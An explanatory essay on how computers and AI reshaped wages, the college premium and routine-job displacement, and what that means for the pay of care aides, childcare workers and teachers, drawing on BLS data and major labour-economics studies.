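# Digital technology, the skills divide and the question of who pays care workers and teachers

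## The jobs, the workers and the payers

Since about 1980, computers have changed who earns what in rich countries. Many people with degrees now produce more in an hour than their predecessors did, and earn more for it. Meanwhile, firms have used software to do much of the routine work that clerks used to do. Care and teaching have changed much less. Washing and dressing a frail man takes about as long as it did forty years ago, and a primary school teacher still teaches one class at a time. Generative AI, which writes text and computer code on request, has renewed the debate since 2022 because it can do some of the work that used to require a degree.

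Economists have mostly studied how technology affects wages separately from why public services cost so much. The two questions are connected because, if technology makes part of the economy richer while another part still needs the same number of human hours, someone has to pay workers in the second part enough to keep them from leaving. It is far from settled who should pay, or how much of the gain from technology ever reaches these workers.

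In May 2025, the median hourly wage in the United States was $65.38 for software engineers, $24.36 for bookkeeping clerks and $17.21 for home care aides, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), a yearly survey of employers. Half the people in a job earn more than the median and half earn less. The median for all jobs was $24.51. With better tools, most recently AI agents that write and test code, an engineer can produce more software in a day than she could a few years ago. Accounting software now does most of the work of matching payments to invoices and entering figures into ledgers, which used to take up much of a clerk's day. An aide might spend an hour helping a woman of eighty-five bathe, dress and eat breakfast, and if she rushed it into half an hour, the woman would get worse care.

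The engineer's job is less secure than her pay suggests. Conor Sen, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, cites Stanford University research that found employment of early-career software developers had fallen nearly 20% from its 2022 peak. The tools that help experienced engineers may also remove firms' reason to hire beginners.

### Basic terms

Productivity is output per hour worked. The engineer's output is working software, but the aide's is hard to separate from the hour itself, since a large part of what the client needs is another person's presence and attention. Statisticians also struggle to measure the productivity of public health services because these mostly have no market price, according to Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025).

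Most economic research on technology and pay defines skill by schooling, counting workers with a college degree as high-skill and those without one as lower-skill. This convention has lasted partly because surveys record degrees but not patience or tact.

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine may do, and a job is a bundle of tasks. The clerk matches invoices, but he also chases late payers and explains odd figures to his boss. Displacement is the transfer of tasks from workers to machines, and it need not mean unemployment. The clerk might spend his freed hours chasing late payers, or his firm might cut its clerks from three to one. If he lost his job and became an aide, earning the median wage in both jobs, his pay would fall by $7.15 an hour, or 29%.

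The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers; the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines and software. Suppose an hour of the engineer's work brings her firm $100 and she gets $60 of it, a labour share of 60%. If new tools raise the hour's output to $150 and her pay to $75, she earns 25% more, but the labour share falls to 50% because her pay grew more slowly than her output. A falling labour share matters for care because governments raise much of their money from wages.

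### Three kinds of work

Labour economists separate service occupations from other work that has to happen face to face, though people often treat all such work as one category. Service occupations are jobs that need little formal education and consist of assisting or caring for others, such as those of aides, cleaners and food servers. The service sector is far wider and includes banks and law firms. Even service occupations are too broad a group for asking who pays the workers.

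| Occupation | Employees, May 2025 (millions) | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | 4.31 | $17.21 |
| Nursing assistants | 1.45 | $20.32 |
| Childcare workers | 0.52 | $16.82 |
| Preschool teachers | 0.48 | $18.34 |
| Elementary school teachers | 1.39 | none given; mean $72,650 a year |
| Registered nurses | 3.38 | $46.90 |
| Janitors and cleaners | 2.21 | $17.71 |
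| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0.86 | $17.07 |
| Waiters and waitresses | 2.27 | $16.94 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1.37 | $24.36 |
| General office clerks | 2.46 | $21.64 |
| Software developers | 1.69 | $65.38 |
| All occupations | 155.50 | $24.51 |

Care work here means paid work looking after children or people who are sick, disabled or old. It includes the aides, nursing assistants and childcare workers at the top of the table, who together hold about 6.3 million jobs, 4% of the total. Most of these jobs require little formal education, and all pay well under the national median. The lowest-paid tenth of childcare workers earn $11.66 an hour or less, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*, a page of the federal database of occupations.

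Official annual wage figures also overstate what care workers earn in a year, because they multiply the hourly wage by 2,080 paid hours. On that basis, the median for aides was $34,900 in 2024. PHI (2025), a research and advocacy group for direct care workers (the aides and nursing assistants who look after old and disabled people), puts these workers' actual median earnings at just under $26,000 a year. Short hours can explain the gap, and PHI names part-time work as a main cause. The inclusion of nursing assistants cannot explain it, because they earn more per hour than aides. PHI estimates that 36% of direct care workers live in low-income households, those below twice the poverty line.

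Nurses and schoolteachers do work that overlaps with care but requires a degree. There are 3.4 million registered nurses and about 3.9 million teachers from kindergarten to the end of secondary school. Teachers' pay is middling, with the mean for elementary teachers only 4% above the mean for all jobs, $69,770. The survey gives no hourly wage for them because they do not work a full 2,080-hour year. Nurses earn much more, with a median nearly twice the national one. Pay in both jobs varies widely by state. Elementary teachers average $97,970 in Washington state and $52,300 in Mississippi, and nurses' pay ranges from about $77,000 in Alabama to $150,280 in California.

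Cleaners, waiters and hairdressers earn almost exactly what aides earn; the median for both hairdressers and aides is $17.21. A household that finds restaurants too expensive can cook at home, but one with a parent who cannot get out of bed has fewer ways to save money. Governments also help pay for aides far more often than for these other services.

Preschool teachers are hard to classify. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says they typically need at least an associate's degree, a two-year college qualification, but their pay is similar to care workers'. The employer survey leaves out the self-employed and anyone a household hires directly, so it misses nannies and many private aides. It counts 519,000 childcare workers, whereas *Childcare Workers*, an occupational profile from the Bureau, gives 991,600 jobs in 2024. Most of the difference is probably people who look after children in their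 own homes or in their clients'.

### The label "low-skill"

Economists class aides and childcare workers as low-skill because the jobs require little schooling, and the label is accurate about schooling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Home Health and Personal Care Aides* lists the typical entry requirements as a high school diploma and short on-the-job training, with no prior experience, and some employers do not require the diploma. The category is also useful in theory because displaced workers can crowd into a job that nearly anyone can enter, which tends to hold down its wage.

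The objection is that the word describes schooling but is taken to describe ability. The same profile describes people who lift clients in and out of bed without injuring the clients or themselves, record the clients' condition, report changes to a supervisor and sometimes, with special training, help with ventilators. Some clients have dementia or other impairments and may turn violent. According to the profile, the work requires compassion towards people in extreme pain, trustworthiness, and care in following instructions about wounds. It also notes that aides need time to learn each client's preferences. This knowledge takes weeks or months to build, no certificate records it, and much of it is lost when the aide quits.

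Others object to what the label implies about pay. Demos' *Where Job Growth is Happening (and What It Means for Workers)*, a post from a progressive American think tank, argues that low wages in care reflect weak labour standards, thin public investment and workers' lack of power, and have little to do with the nature of the work. It compares care with manufacturing, where jobs became well paid only after decades of union organising. The comparison is partial because factories were also raising output per worker in those decades, so employers had growing revenue per hour to bargain over. Revenue per hour grows much less at an agency that sells hours of care.

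Still, the pay table gives the critics some support. Preschool teachers have more schooling than general office clerks usually need, yet earn $3.30 an hour less. If schooling set pay, they would earn more. Economists use the term "care penalty" for the part of such gaps that schooling, experience and other measured traits cannot explain. The label "low-skill" doesn't show whether an aide earns $17.21 because the necessary abilities are common or because the agencies and governments that buy her time have settled on that price. It describes credentials and pay, not how hard the work is to do well.

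### Where the jobs are growing

Home health and personal care aides are the largest occupation in the United States, ahead of shop assistants and fast-food workers, and the lead is widening. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), American payrolls grew by 885,000 between October 2025 and October 2026. Health care and social assistance, the sector that covers hospitals, nursing homes, home care and child care, accounted for 519,000 of those jobs, nearly three in five. Almost three-quarters of all aides work in two of the sector's industries, home health care and "individual and family services". These two industries account for under 4% of American jobs but added 229,000, about a quarter of the national growth.

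The November issue of *The Employment Situation* (2026) revised the total for September and October down by 78,000 jobs. It put average growth over the previous twelve months at 67,000 jobs a month, of which health care, excluding social assistance, accounted for 30,000. In 2025, by Sen's figures, health care had already added nearly 400,000 jobs while total payrolls grew by 181,000, so employment in the rest of the economy fell.

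The job growth is in care for the old and the sick. Child care services lost about 12,000 jobs in the year to October 2026, and private education added only about 6,000. Most schoolteachers work in the public sector, so their numbers depend on school budgets.

Official projections continue these trends. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts 5.9 million more jobs by 2035, 37% of them in private health care and social assistance. Office and administrative work is expected to lose 752,100 jobs, while computer and mathematical jobs grow by 7.3%. Aides alone account for 847,300 of the new jobs, or about one in seven, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). The forecast for aides deserves more trust than those for office and computer jobs because it relies on the ageing of the population, which is largely known in advance. The other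 two assume that technology advances at its historical pace. The bureau warns that its methods would probably fail if progress were much faster, and that warning applies now, given what AI systems learned to do in 2026.

The economic data company Haver Analytics found that in the United Kingdom and Japan, as in the United States, health and social care jobs grew three to four times as fast as jobs overall from the end of 2023 to September 2025. They were approaching 14–15% of employment. Growth in the euro area was weaker. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, roughly one job in ten is in health or social care.

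### Who pays

Money for care comes from households, insurance contributions and taxes, and relatives provide a great deal of care unpaid. A couple may pay a nanny out of their wages. Workers in Germany pay into a compulsory insurance fund for long-term care. A daughter who cuts her working hours to look after her father loses earnings, which no care budget records. This mix affects how many care jobs exist. In New York, the Empire Center's *health workforce jumps by another 10 percent* counts 171 aides for every 1,000 residents aged 65 or over, about two and a half times the national rate. The main payer there is Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The gap is hard to explain without this public money, because New Yorkers are not two and a half times as frail as other Americans.

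Computers raised the pay of some workers and took over the tasks of others, which raises the question of who gained and why. Displaced clerks who move into service work may push down the wages of care aides, while spending by well-paid engineers may push those wages up. Evidence is needed to tell which effect is larger. Generative AI may repeat this pattern or reverse it, since it now performs many of the engineers' own tasks. Meanwhile, rising pay in other jobs makes an hour of care more expensive even when the care itself doesn't change, which economists call the Baumol effect.

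More expensive care does not guarantee better-paid carers, so their pay needs a separate explanation. It also matters whether sensors, robots or AI tutors could let one carer or teacher do more without lowering quality. Another question is how households, insurers and taxpayers divide the bill. Governments cover much of it, and if automation moves income from wages to profits, their revenue may weaken just as the cost rises. Several current proposals would tax AI and spend the money on care jobs, and how good an idea that is depends on the answers to most of the earlier questions.

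## How computers raised the pay of skilled workers and displaced routine work

After 1979 the pay gap between American college graduates and other workers widened sharply, even though the number of graduates was still growing. A larger supply of workers usually lowers their pay, so demand for graduates must have been growing even faster. Most economists attributed this to technology and called it skill-biased technical change.

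The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen had already seen this puzzle in the Netherlands, where educated workers' wages rose for decades even as their numbers grew. According to *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, by the MIT economist David Autor (2022), Tinbergen described a race in 1974 between technology, which raises the demand for skill, and schooling, which raises the supply.

### The race between schooling and technology

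The usual model has two groups of workers, graduates (the skilled) and everyone else (the less skilled). It comes down to one equation:

ln(wH/wL) = ((σ − 1)/σ) × ln(AH/AL) − (1/σ) × ln(H/L)

Here wH and wL are the hourly wages of skilled and less-skilled workers, so wH/wL is the skill premium. H and L are the hours each group works, AH and AL measure how productive an hour of each group's work is with the technology of the time, and ln is the natural logarithm. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily firms swap one group for the other when relative pay changes. If σ is 1.4, a 1% rise in the premium leads firms to cut the ratio of skilled to less-skilled hours by about 1.4%. The equation follows from assuming that σ is constant and that each group's wage equals what its last hour of work adds to output.

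Suppose graduates earn $30 an hour and other workers $20, a premium of 1.5. With σ at 1.4, the coefficient on relative productivity is 0.4/1.4, about 0.29, and the coefficient on the ratio of graduates to other workers is 1/1.4, about 0.71. If new software doubles graduates' productivity relative to other workers', the premium rises by about 22% (2 to the power 0.29), to 1.83. If instead the ratio of graduates to other workers rises by 10%, the premium falls by about 7%, to 1.40. To cancel the doubling, the ratio would have to rise by 32%.

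When graduates become more productive, their work gets cheaper, and because σ is above one, firms switch to it enough to want more graduates. With σ at 0.5, the same doubling of productivity would halve the premium, because firms would need fewer graduate hours to get the graduate work they wanted.

The figure of 1.4 comes from Katz and Murphy's *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987* (1992). They combined 320 groups of American workers into two, counting a person with some college as about 0.7 of a high school graduate and 0.3 of a college graduate. They then fitted the yearly premium to the relative supply of graduates and a steady time trend, which stood in for technology. A 1% rise in relative supply was associated with a fall of about 0.71% in the premium. The 0.71 equals 1/σ, so σ is about 1.41. The time trend added 3.3% a year to the premium.

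The relative supply of graduates grew by about 4.5% a year, which on its own would have lowered the premium by 3.2% a year. Rising demand for graduates pushed the premium up, and over the whole period the two effects nearly cancelled out. The premium moved when the growth of supply changed. It fell in the 1970s, when college enrolment surged, partly because men could defer the Vietnam draft by enrolling. It rose sharply in the 1980s, when supply grew more slowly.

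Katz and Murphy themselves doubted an estimate based on 25 yearly observations that were not independent of one another. Their equation also fits badly around 1980, just when the premium changed direction. The time trend is a weak stand-in for technology because it picks up anything that grew steadily in those years, and the equation includes no measure of computers.

### Where the model fails

The model predicted less well beyond the years it was built on. According to Acemoglu and Autor's lecture slides *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2023), it implies that the premium should have risen by 25 log points between 1992 and 2008 (a log point is roughly 1%), but the premium rose by 12. To reconcile the model with the data, one has to assume either that demand for graduates slowed just as the internet reached most offices, or that σ had risen.

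A more serious problem is that many workers' pay fell. In the standard version of the model, better tools for graduates can increase inequality but still raise everyone's pay at least a little, because other workers' labour becomes scarcer relative to the graduates' output. Between 1979 and 2017, however, the real weekly earnings of American men working full time fell by 25% for those who had not finished high school, 21% for those with only a high school diploma and 10% for those with some college. Men with postgraduate degrees gained 43%. Autor, who reports these figures, points out that a glut of less-educated workers cannot be the reason, because the share of working hours supplied by people with a high school education or less dropped from over 75% in 1963 to under 40% in 2017.

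The implied technological change is also implausibly large. If the trend adds 3.3% a year to the premium and the coefficient on relative productivity is 0.29, graduates' productivity relative to other workers must have grown by about 11.3% a year, doubling every six and a half years. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, calculate that this would have added at least 1.9% a year to total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. Actual growth between 1963 and 1987 was 1.2% a year.

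Finally, the model has only two kinds of worker, so it cannot represent the decline in middle-paid jobs. Factory, clerical and sales jobs shrank as a share of employment, while well-paid professional jobs and low-paid service jobs both grew. Economists call this pattern job polarisation.

### Routine, abstract and manual tasks

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, started by asking what computers can do. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules written by a programmer. A routine task in this sense need not be dull or easy. Adding up a ledger is routine, and so is moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. Driving through city traffic was not routine in 2003, though most adults could do it, because nobody knew how to write down the rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had described this difficulty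 in 1966, writing that "we can know more than we can tell."

Economists usually divide the remaining tasks into abstract and manual ones.

| Kind of task | Examples | Effect of computers before generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Adding up figures, looking up share prices, watching the temperature of a steel line | Replaced workers |
| Abstract | Leading a team, testing a hypothesis, making a legal argument | Made workers more productive |
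| Manual | Cleaning a room, waiting at tables, helping an old person dress | Little effect either way |

Manual tasks can be hard for machines and still pay people little. Autor's example is a hotel cleaner, who has to judge that a soda can on the floor is rubbish but that a perfume bottle probably fell there by accident. Most adults can make that judgement with little training, so hotels rarely have to pay much for it.

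In the 2003 model, output equals (routine labour + computers)^(1−β) × (non-routine labour)^β, where β is the weight of non-routine tasks in production. Computers and routine labour are added together, so one can replace the other. Non-routine labour multiplies that sum, so each non-routine worker becomes more valuable as computing gets cheaper and firms use more of it. No firm will pay a clerk more than it would pay for a computer that does the same amount of work, so the routine wage falls with the price of computing. If β is one half, halving the price of computing halves the wage for a unit of routine work and doubles the wage for a unit of non-routine work. Some clerks then move to non-routine jobs. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) extends the equation to AI by adding a third kind of labour and the workers who build the AI.

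Autor and his co-authors left manual tasks out of their model because they thought computers neither strongly replaced nor strongly helped the people doing them. As a result, their model, which economists use most often to explain how computers changed jobs, does not cover care work.

To test the idea, Autor and colleagues used the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a government handbook whose examiners had rated over 12,000 occupations for requirements such as mathematical reasoning and finger dexterity. They matched the ratings to census and survey records of who did which job from 1960 to 1998, and scored each kind of task so that the 1960 average was 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the average score fell by 8.7 points for routine mental tasks and by 4.3 for routine physical ones. It rose by 6.8 for analytical tasks and by 11.5 for managing and dealing with people. Routine work was still increasing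 in the 1960s, before most firms had computers.

Tasks changed most in the industries that computerised fastest. Industries with the most routine work in 1960 tended to use computers most by 1997, although that relationship accounts for only a tenth of the variation among 140 industries. The changes in tasks could explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. A bookkeeper's work in 1998, for example, might have been quite different from a bookkeeper's in 1970.

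The Dictionary is weakest on care jobs. It sampled service occupations thinly, and the scale the researchers took from it for non-routine physical work measured the coordination of eyes, hands and feet. That scale suits a bus driver's work but probably captures very little of what an aide does when she calms a frightened client. The evidence that computers had little effect on care work therefore rests more on common observation than on these scores.

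The task approach explains polarisation fairly easily. Routine work was concentrated in middle-paid jobs such as clerk and machine operator, and the tasks that programmers could not automate were mostly at the top and bottom of the pay scale. The approach's predictions about pay are less definite. Autor argues that wages for abstract work should rise, but that wages at the bottom could rise or fall because displaced workers may take service jobs and push down wages there.

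### Displacement and productivity

Acemoglu and Restrepo add a term to the equation for the skill premium to represent the range of tasks each group performs. Automation changes that range. When it replaces less-skilled workers in some tasks, the premium rises by the share of their tasks that they lose, divided by σ. The share is weighted by how productive the workers were at each task. With σ at 1.4, losing 10% of their tasks raises the premium by about 7%, even if nobody becomes better at the tasks they still do.

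Automation affects the wages of less-skilled workers in two ways. Workers who lose tasks to machines compete for the tasks that remain, which lowers their pay. Economists call this the displacement effect. Machines also do the lost tasks more cheaply, which lowers prices and raises output, so firms want more labour for the tasks machines cannot do. This productivity effect raises pay. Less-skilled wages fall when the displacement effect is larger. If the lost tasks belonged to less-skilled workers, skilled wages rise in either case, because the work done alongside theirs now costs less.

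Suppose less-skilled workers earn 40% of all income and machines take over a tenth of their tasks, cutting their share to 36%. If output stayed the same, their average pay would fall by 10%. Output would have to grow by 11% to make up the loss. If the machines save 30% on each task, which is Acemoglu and Restrepo's figure for industrial robots, total costs fall by only 1.2%, because those tasks made up 4% of costs. The extra investment this saving encourages is unlikely to close the gap.

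A machine only slightly cheaper than a clerk will displace the clerk just as surely as a much more productive one, but it will add almost nothing to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. It also explains how the college premium could rise so much without rapid productivity growth. If automation cut the cost of each task it took over by 30%, it could account for the whole rise in the premium between 1963 and 1987 with total factor productivity growing by only 0.54% a year, well below the actual 1.2%.

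That calculation shows what automation could have done. To estimate what it did, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 44 American industries. Between 1987 and 2016, an extra 10% of displacement in an industry went with about 8% more demand for graduates relative to other workers, and displacement explained about 30% of the differences between industries. The effect looks smaller across the whole economy, where they estimate that displacement within industries could account for up to 0.44 percentage points of a total shift towards graduates of about 2.4% a year, or less than a fifth.

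Automation would have left people without work long ago if new kinds of work had not appeared. More than 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940, according to research by Autor and others described in Autor's review. The creation of new tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1950 to 1987 but fell behind it from 1987 to 2017. Until 1980, most new jobs for people without degrees were in construction, factories, transport, offices and sales, which paid middling wages. After 1980, they were increasingly in personal services.

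*Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2022 article in *Econometrica*, directly tests how displacement affected wages. They divided American workers into 500 groups by sex, age, education, race and whether they were born in the country. For each group, they looked at its members' industries and occupations in 1980 and how far those industries later automated routine tasks. Using 1980 jobs captures the losses of workers who later changed occupation. A comparison of pay by current occupation would count a clerk who lost her job and became a cleaner as a cleaner, and miss her loss.

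The more exposed a group was to automation in 1980, the worse its pay did over the next 36 years. Most groups still gained, but the most exposed groups, nearly all with a high school education or less, lost real pay. By Autor's account, the article attributes 50% to 70% of the growth in inequality between groups to automation, along with the whole fall in real wages for men who did not finish high school. Exposure and pay were not linked in this way from 1950 to 1980, so it is hard to argue that the exposed groups had already been losing ground for some other reason.

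The 50–70% figure covers only the gaps between groups. Most earnings inequality is among people with the same schooling, which a comparison of group averages cannot explain.

### How gains reach the owners of capital

When a firm uses software to do a clerk's task, the money that paid her wage goes partly to customers, through lower prices, and partly to the owners of the software or the firm. If this happens across the economy, the labour share of output falls. In official American figures, it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. If workers had received their 1987 share of 2019 output, their average pay would have been 16% higher. The rich own a disproportionate amount of company shares and other capital, so this shift also widens the gap between households.

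The 16% comes from simple arithmetic that assumes output would have been the same without the automation. Autor and Kausik (2026) dispute this assumption in *Resolving the automation paradox*, arguing that the falling labour share has raised American wages and that a further fall would raise them again.

Autor and Kausik start from the identity that the average wage equals the labour share times output per hour. Automation cuts the labour share, which lowers the wage, but it can also raise output per hour. The wage is zero if the labour share is zero, while at a share of 100% workers receive all the output but machines add nothing to it. Under fairly mild conditions, the wage is highest at a share somewhere in between. Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, this wage-maximising share depends only on capital per hour of work. If the actual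 labour share is above it, automation raises the average wage even as the labour share falls.

To find out which side of the peak countries are on, they fitted a standard production function to American data for 1954–2019 and to data for Japan and ten European countries, mostly for 1995–2021. They estimated that the labour share was too high to maximise wages in all twelve countries. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the labour share raises the average wage by 2.4%. In an economy that produces $100 per hour worked, with a labour share of 60%, the share would fall to 59.4% and the wage would rise from $60 to $61.44. Output would have to rise to about $103.40 an hour, and the income of capital owners would rise proportionally more than wages, from $40 to about $42.

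By this estimate, the falling labour share accounted for 16% of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019. Most of the rest came from general productivity growth and extra capital per worker. In the other countries the labour share rose slightly on average. By the same estimate, this held wage growth back by about 6%.

The theorem is sound given its assumptions, but the estimates deserve more caution. The fitted equation accounts for 23% of the variation it is meant to explain in the American data and 15% in the other countries. The margin of error around the 2.4 is very narrow, but it reflects uncertainty about only one coefficient, not about the form of the equation. The result also depends on the unit used to count capital, because the main term in the formula is the labour share multiplied by the logarithm of capital per hour, and that logarithm changes with the unit.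 Counting capital in hundreds of dollars instead of single dollars, with everything else the same, would turn the American gain into a loss. The choice of unit is therefore an unstated assumption about how much a dollar of capital can do in a worker's place.

Autor and Kausik acknowledge two other limits. First, they assume competition. If the labour share fell because firms gained market power and charged more or paid less, nothing offsets labour's smaller share and wages fall. Second, their result is about the average wage, which can rise while pay in some sectors falls. An average that includes software engineers could rise by 2.4% while an aide's hourly rate stayed the same. Their finding is therefore compatible with Acemoglu and Restrepo's, in which most groups gained and the most exposed lost.

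### Unions, minimum wages and trade

As computers spread after 1980, union membership in the United States fell, the minimum wage lost much of its value to inflation, and imports grew. Katz and Autor (1999), in *Changes in the Wage Structure and Earnings Inequality*, treat pay as the joint result of supply, demand and institutions such as unions and minimum wages. Unions tend to narrow pay gaps within a firm and across an industry, and a minimum wage holds up the lowest wages, so losing either would widen inequality even without computers. Because all these changes happened over the same decades, we cannot tell from timing alone how much each contributed.

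The best evidence for technology's role is that the tasks people do at work changed. A weaker union might cut a clerk's pay, but there is no obvious reason it would move her from filing to solving problems. Autor and colleagues found this shift within industries, within occupations and among workers with the same schooling, whereas trade should mostly shrink whole industries, such as textiles. Trade and technology are hard to separate fully, since a firm that sends its data entry abroad also removes routine tasks at home, and Acemoglu and Autor note that offshoring may have the same effect as a technology that replaces skills.

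Between 1993 and 2010, middle-paid jobs also fell as a share of employment across the European Union, although many member countries had stronger unions and higher wage floors than the United States. Katz and Murphy observed that wage gaps had begun to widen in almost all rich countries by the mid-1980s, but by very different amounts. Most likely, technology changed the mix of jobs nearly everywhere, while national institutions strongly influenced how much pay changed as a result.

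Trade appears to have had only a minor effect in the early figures. Katz and Murphy estimated that between 1979 and 1985 it cut demand for men who had not finished high school by between 0.6% and 1.5%, and for women by between 2.2% and 4%. Over the whole period they studied, relative demand for college graduates grew by around 4.5% a year. But their data stop in 1987, before the surge in Chinese imports that eliminated many American factory jobs in the 1990s and 2000s, so trade may have played a larger role later.

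The effects of unions and automation are harder to separate because of how economists measure automation. When Acemoglu and Restrepo compare industries, they count any fall in an industry's labour share as displacement if changes in wages and the cost of capital cannot explain it. If a firm broke its union and kept more of the revenue as profit, some of that fall would be counted as automation. In their 2022 article, they control for falling union membership and growing market power, and still find a link between exposure to automation and pay. This helps a good deal, but it depends on how accurately union strength and market power are measured.

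None of these accounts fully explains women's pay. Women shifted away from routine tasks more than men did, yet their real earnings rose at every level of schooling from 1979 to 2017, though very little for the least educated. Women were also moving into better jobs and working more continuously in those years, which may have outweighed what they lost through automation.

Software had hardly changed the work of home care aides and childcare workers, so institutions such as the minimum wage probably affected their pay more directly than automation did.

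## Why displaced workers moved into service jobs

Automation can still affect care workers indirectly, by changing how many other people need jobs like theirs and how much customers spend on such work. Autor and the economist David Dorn traced this effect in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013). Service occupations' share of American working hours rose from 9.9% in 1980 to 12.9% in 2005, and from 12.9% to 19.8% among workers with no college education. The real hourly pay of service workers grew by 6.4% a decade, or about 17% over the 25 years.

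Pay in service jobs such as cleaning and care rose, although an influx of displaced clerks and machine operators should, by itself, have lowered it. Jobs and pay usually rise together only when customers want more of the work, so Autor and Dorn had to explain why demand grew as well as why more workers moved in.

### How cheaper computers can create service jobs

Their model has two products, in-person services and goods, where "goods" covers everything that service workers do not produce. Graduates do the abstract tasks in making goods. Workers without degrees choose between routine tasks in making goods and manual tasks in services. They differ in how good they are at routine tasks but are equally good at service work. The price of computing falls year after year, which drives all the other changes in the model.

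As in the 2003 model, a unit of routine work loses value when computing gets cheaper. The slowest clerks and machine operators leave first, because they were earning little more than they could as cleaners. Faster ones follow as the price of computing keeps falling. Goods also become cheaper relative to services, since a haircut or a bath for a frail client takes as much labour as before.

Whether the new service workers find customers depends on what households do with the money they save on goods. Suppose a household spends $80 a week on goods and $20 on services, and the price of goods then halves. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, the household will spend about $26 on services. If the elasticity is 2, the household will spend only about $11 on services, because it will switch to the cheaper goods, perhaps by buying a better oven and eating out less.

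Autor and Dorn derive one condition for employment and another for pay. Workers without degrees keep moving into services, as computing gets ever cheaper, if

1/σc > 1 − (1 − 1/σr)/b

σc is the elasticity between goods and services in households' spending, σr is the elasticity between computers and routine workers in production, and b is the weight of routine tasks in making goods, whether people or computers do them. The left side reflects how fast pay in services rises as computers increase the output of goods. The right side reflects how fast pay rises for routine workers, who also gain something from working in a more productive economy. People leave routine work only if pay rises faster in services.

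This condition holds whenever σr is larger than σc, meaning that firms can replace clerks with computers more easily than households can replace services with goods. It can also hold when σr is smaller. For example, if b is one half and σr is 1.25, workers move into services as long as σc is below about 1.67. With the same b and σr at 2 or more, they move whatever σc is, because routine pay stops growing.

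The condition for service workers' pay to keep up with graduates' is stricter, as the elasticity σc must be no higher than one. Graduates' pay rises in proportion to the output of goods, because computers make their work more productive. An hour of service work produces no more than before, so service workers' pay can rise only if the price of services does. When the output of goods grows by 1% relative to services, the relative price of services rises by 1/σc per cent. The two groups' pay therefore grows at the same rate if σc is one, and service workers fall further and further behind if it is higher.

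One of the two conditions can be met without the other. With the numbers above and σc at 1.3, workers would keep moving into services while the gap between their pay and graduates' pay widened. Growth in service jobs is therefore weak evidence that the people in them are doing well.

Some of the assumptions fit care better than others. Treating all services alike probably understates the demand for looking after a frail parent, which few goods can replace. Assuming that everyone is equally good at service work ignores the skills that aides learn on the job. It also rules out barriers to entry, though a displaced clerk who can become an aide within weeks needs a degree to teach or nurse.

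### Comparing 722 local labour markets

Because so much else changed after 1980, Autor and Dorn tested the theory by comparing the 722 commuting zones that cover the mainland United States. A commuting zone is a group of counties within which most residents also work. They ranked occupations by how much routine work they involved relative to abstract and manual work, and counted the top third as routine-intensive. Each zone's routine share was the proportion of its workers in those occupations. If the theory is right, a zone with a high share of clerks and machine operators in 1980 had more tasks that computers could take over, so more of its workers would have moved into services.

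Zones with larger shares of routine jobs adopted computers faster, and more of their workers without degrees moved into service jobs. Pay in these zones grew more at the top and bottom of the wage distribution than in the middle. These zones also attracted more graduates from elsewhere.

A city might have had many clerks in 1980 because of a temporary boom in, say, insurance, and the end of that boom could have sent clerks into restaurant work even without computers. To deal with this, Autor and Dorn used an instrument, a variable that predicts the routine share but should have no other connection with later service jobs. For each zone, they multiplied each industry's local share of employment in 1950 by the proportion of routine jobs in that industry in other states, then added up the results to get a predicted routine share. Local industries change slowly, so the prediction was still informative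 for 1980, and no boom of the late 1970s could have influenced it. The link between the routine share and later service jobs held up when they used this instrument.

A city's old industrial mix might still affect service jobs in other ways, for instance by exposing the city to foreign competition. But zones with large shares of routine jobs did not gain service jobs any faster in the 1950s and 1960s, so a permanent feature of those places is unlikely to explain the later growth. The comparison is also better at showing where service jobs grew than how many service jobs computers created nationally, because people and businesses move between zones.

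### Spending by high earners

Computers may also have created service jobs by making some customers richer. A well-paid lawyer has less time to cook and clean, and more money to pay someone else to do it. Mazzolari and Ragusa (2013), in *Spillovers from High-Skill Consumption to Low-Skill Labor Markets*, studied services that replace work people could do at home, such as restaurant meals, cleaning, repairs and babysitting. In American spending diaries from 2004, these services took up 4.5% of the household budget when the head of the household had not finished high school and 11% when the head had a postgraduate degree. In couples where both partners worked, the share spent on them rose about twice as much with the woman's pay as with the man's.

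The incentive to buy services depends on the pay gap between customer and worker. At 2025 median wages, before tax and fees, an hour of a childcare worker's time costs a software engineer about a quarter of an hour's pay and a general office clerk more than three-quarters. If care workers' wages rose as fast as engineers', engineers would have no new reason to buy more hours. Service jobs that depend on high earners' spending therefore depend partly on the pay inequality that makes the services affordable.

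Mazzolari and Ragusa measured the effect by comparing 242 American cities between 1980 and 2005. They looked at whether hours worked in these services grew faster where the best-paid tenth of workers took a growing share of all wages. That share also rises when low wages fall, which would make services cheaper and distort the result. To avoid this, they predicted how much top pay would grow in each city from the occupations its high earners held in 1980 and how fast pay in those occupations grew elsewhere.

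A city where the top tenth's share rose by 4 percentage points more than elsewhere had about 8% more growth in hours worked in these services. For workers without degrees, the same 4-point difference went with average pay growth of 1.6% in these services and 1.1% in other jobs. For the lowest paid, it went with a gain of 0.4% in these services and a loss of 1.2% in other jobs. Both pay and hours rose in these services, as would be expected if customer demand caused the change.

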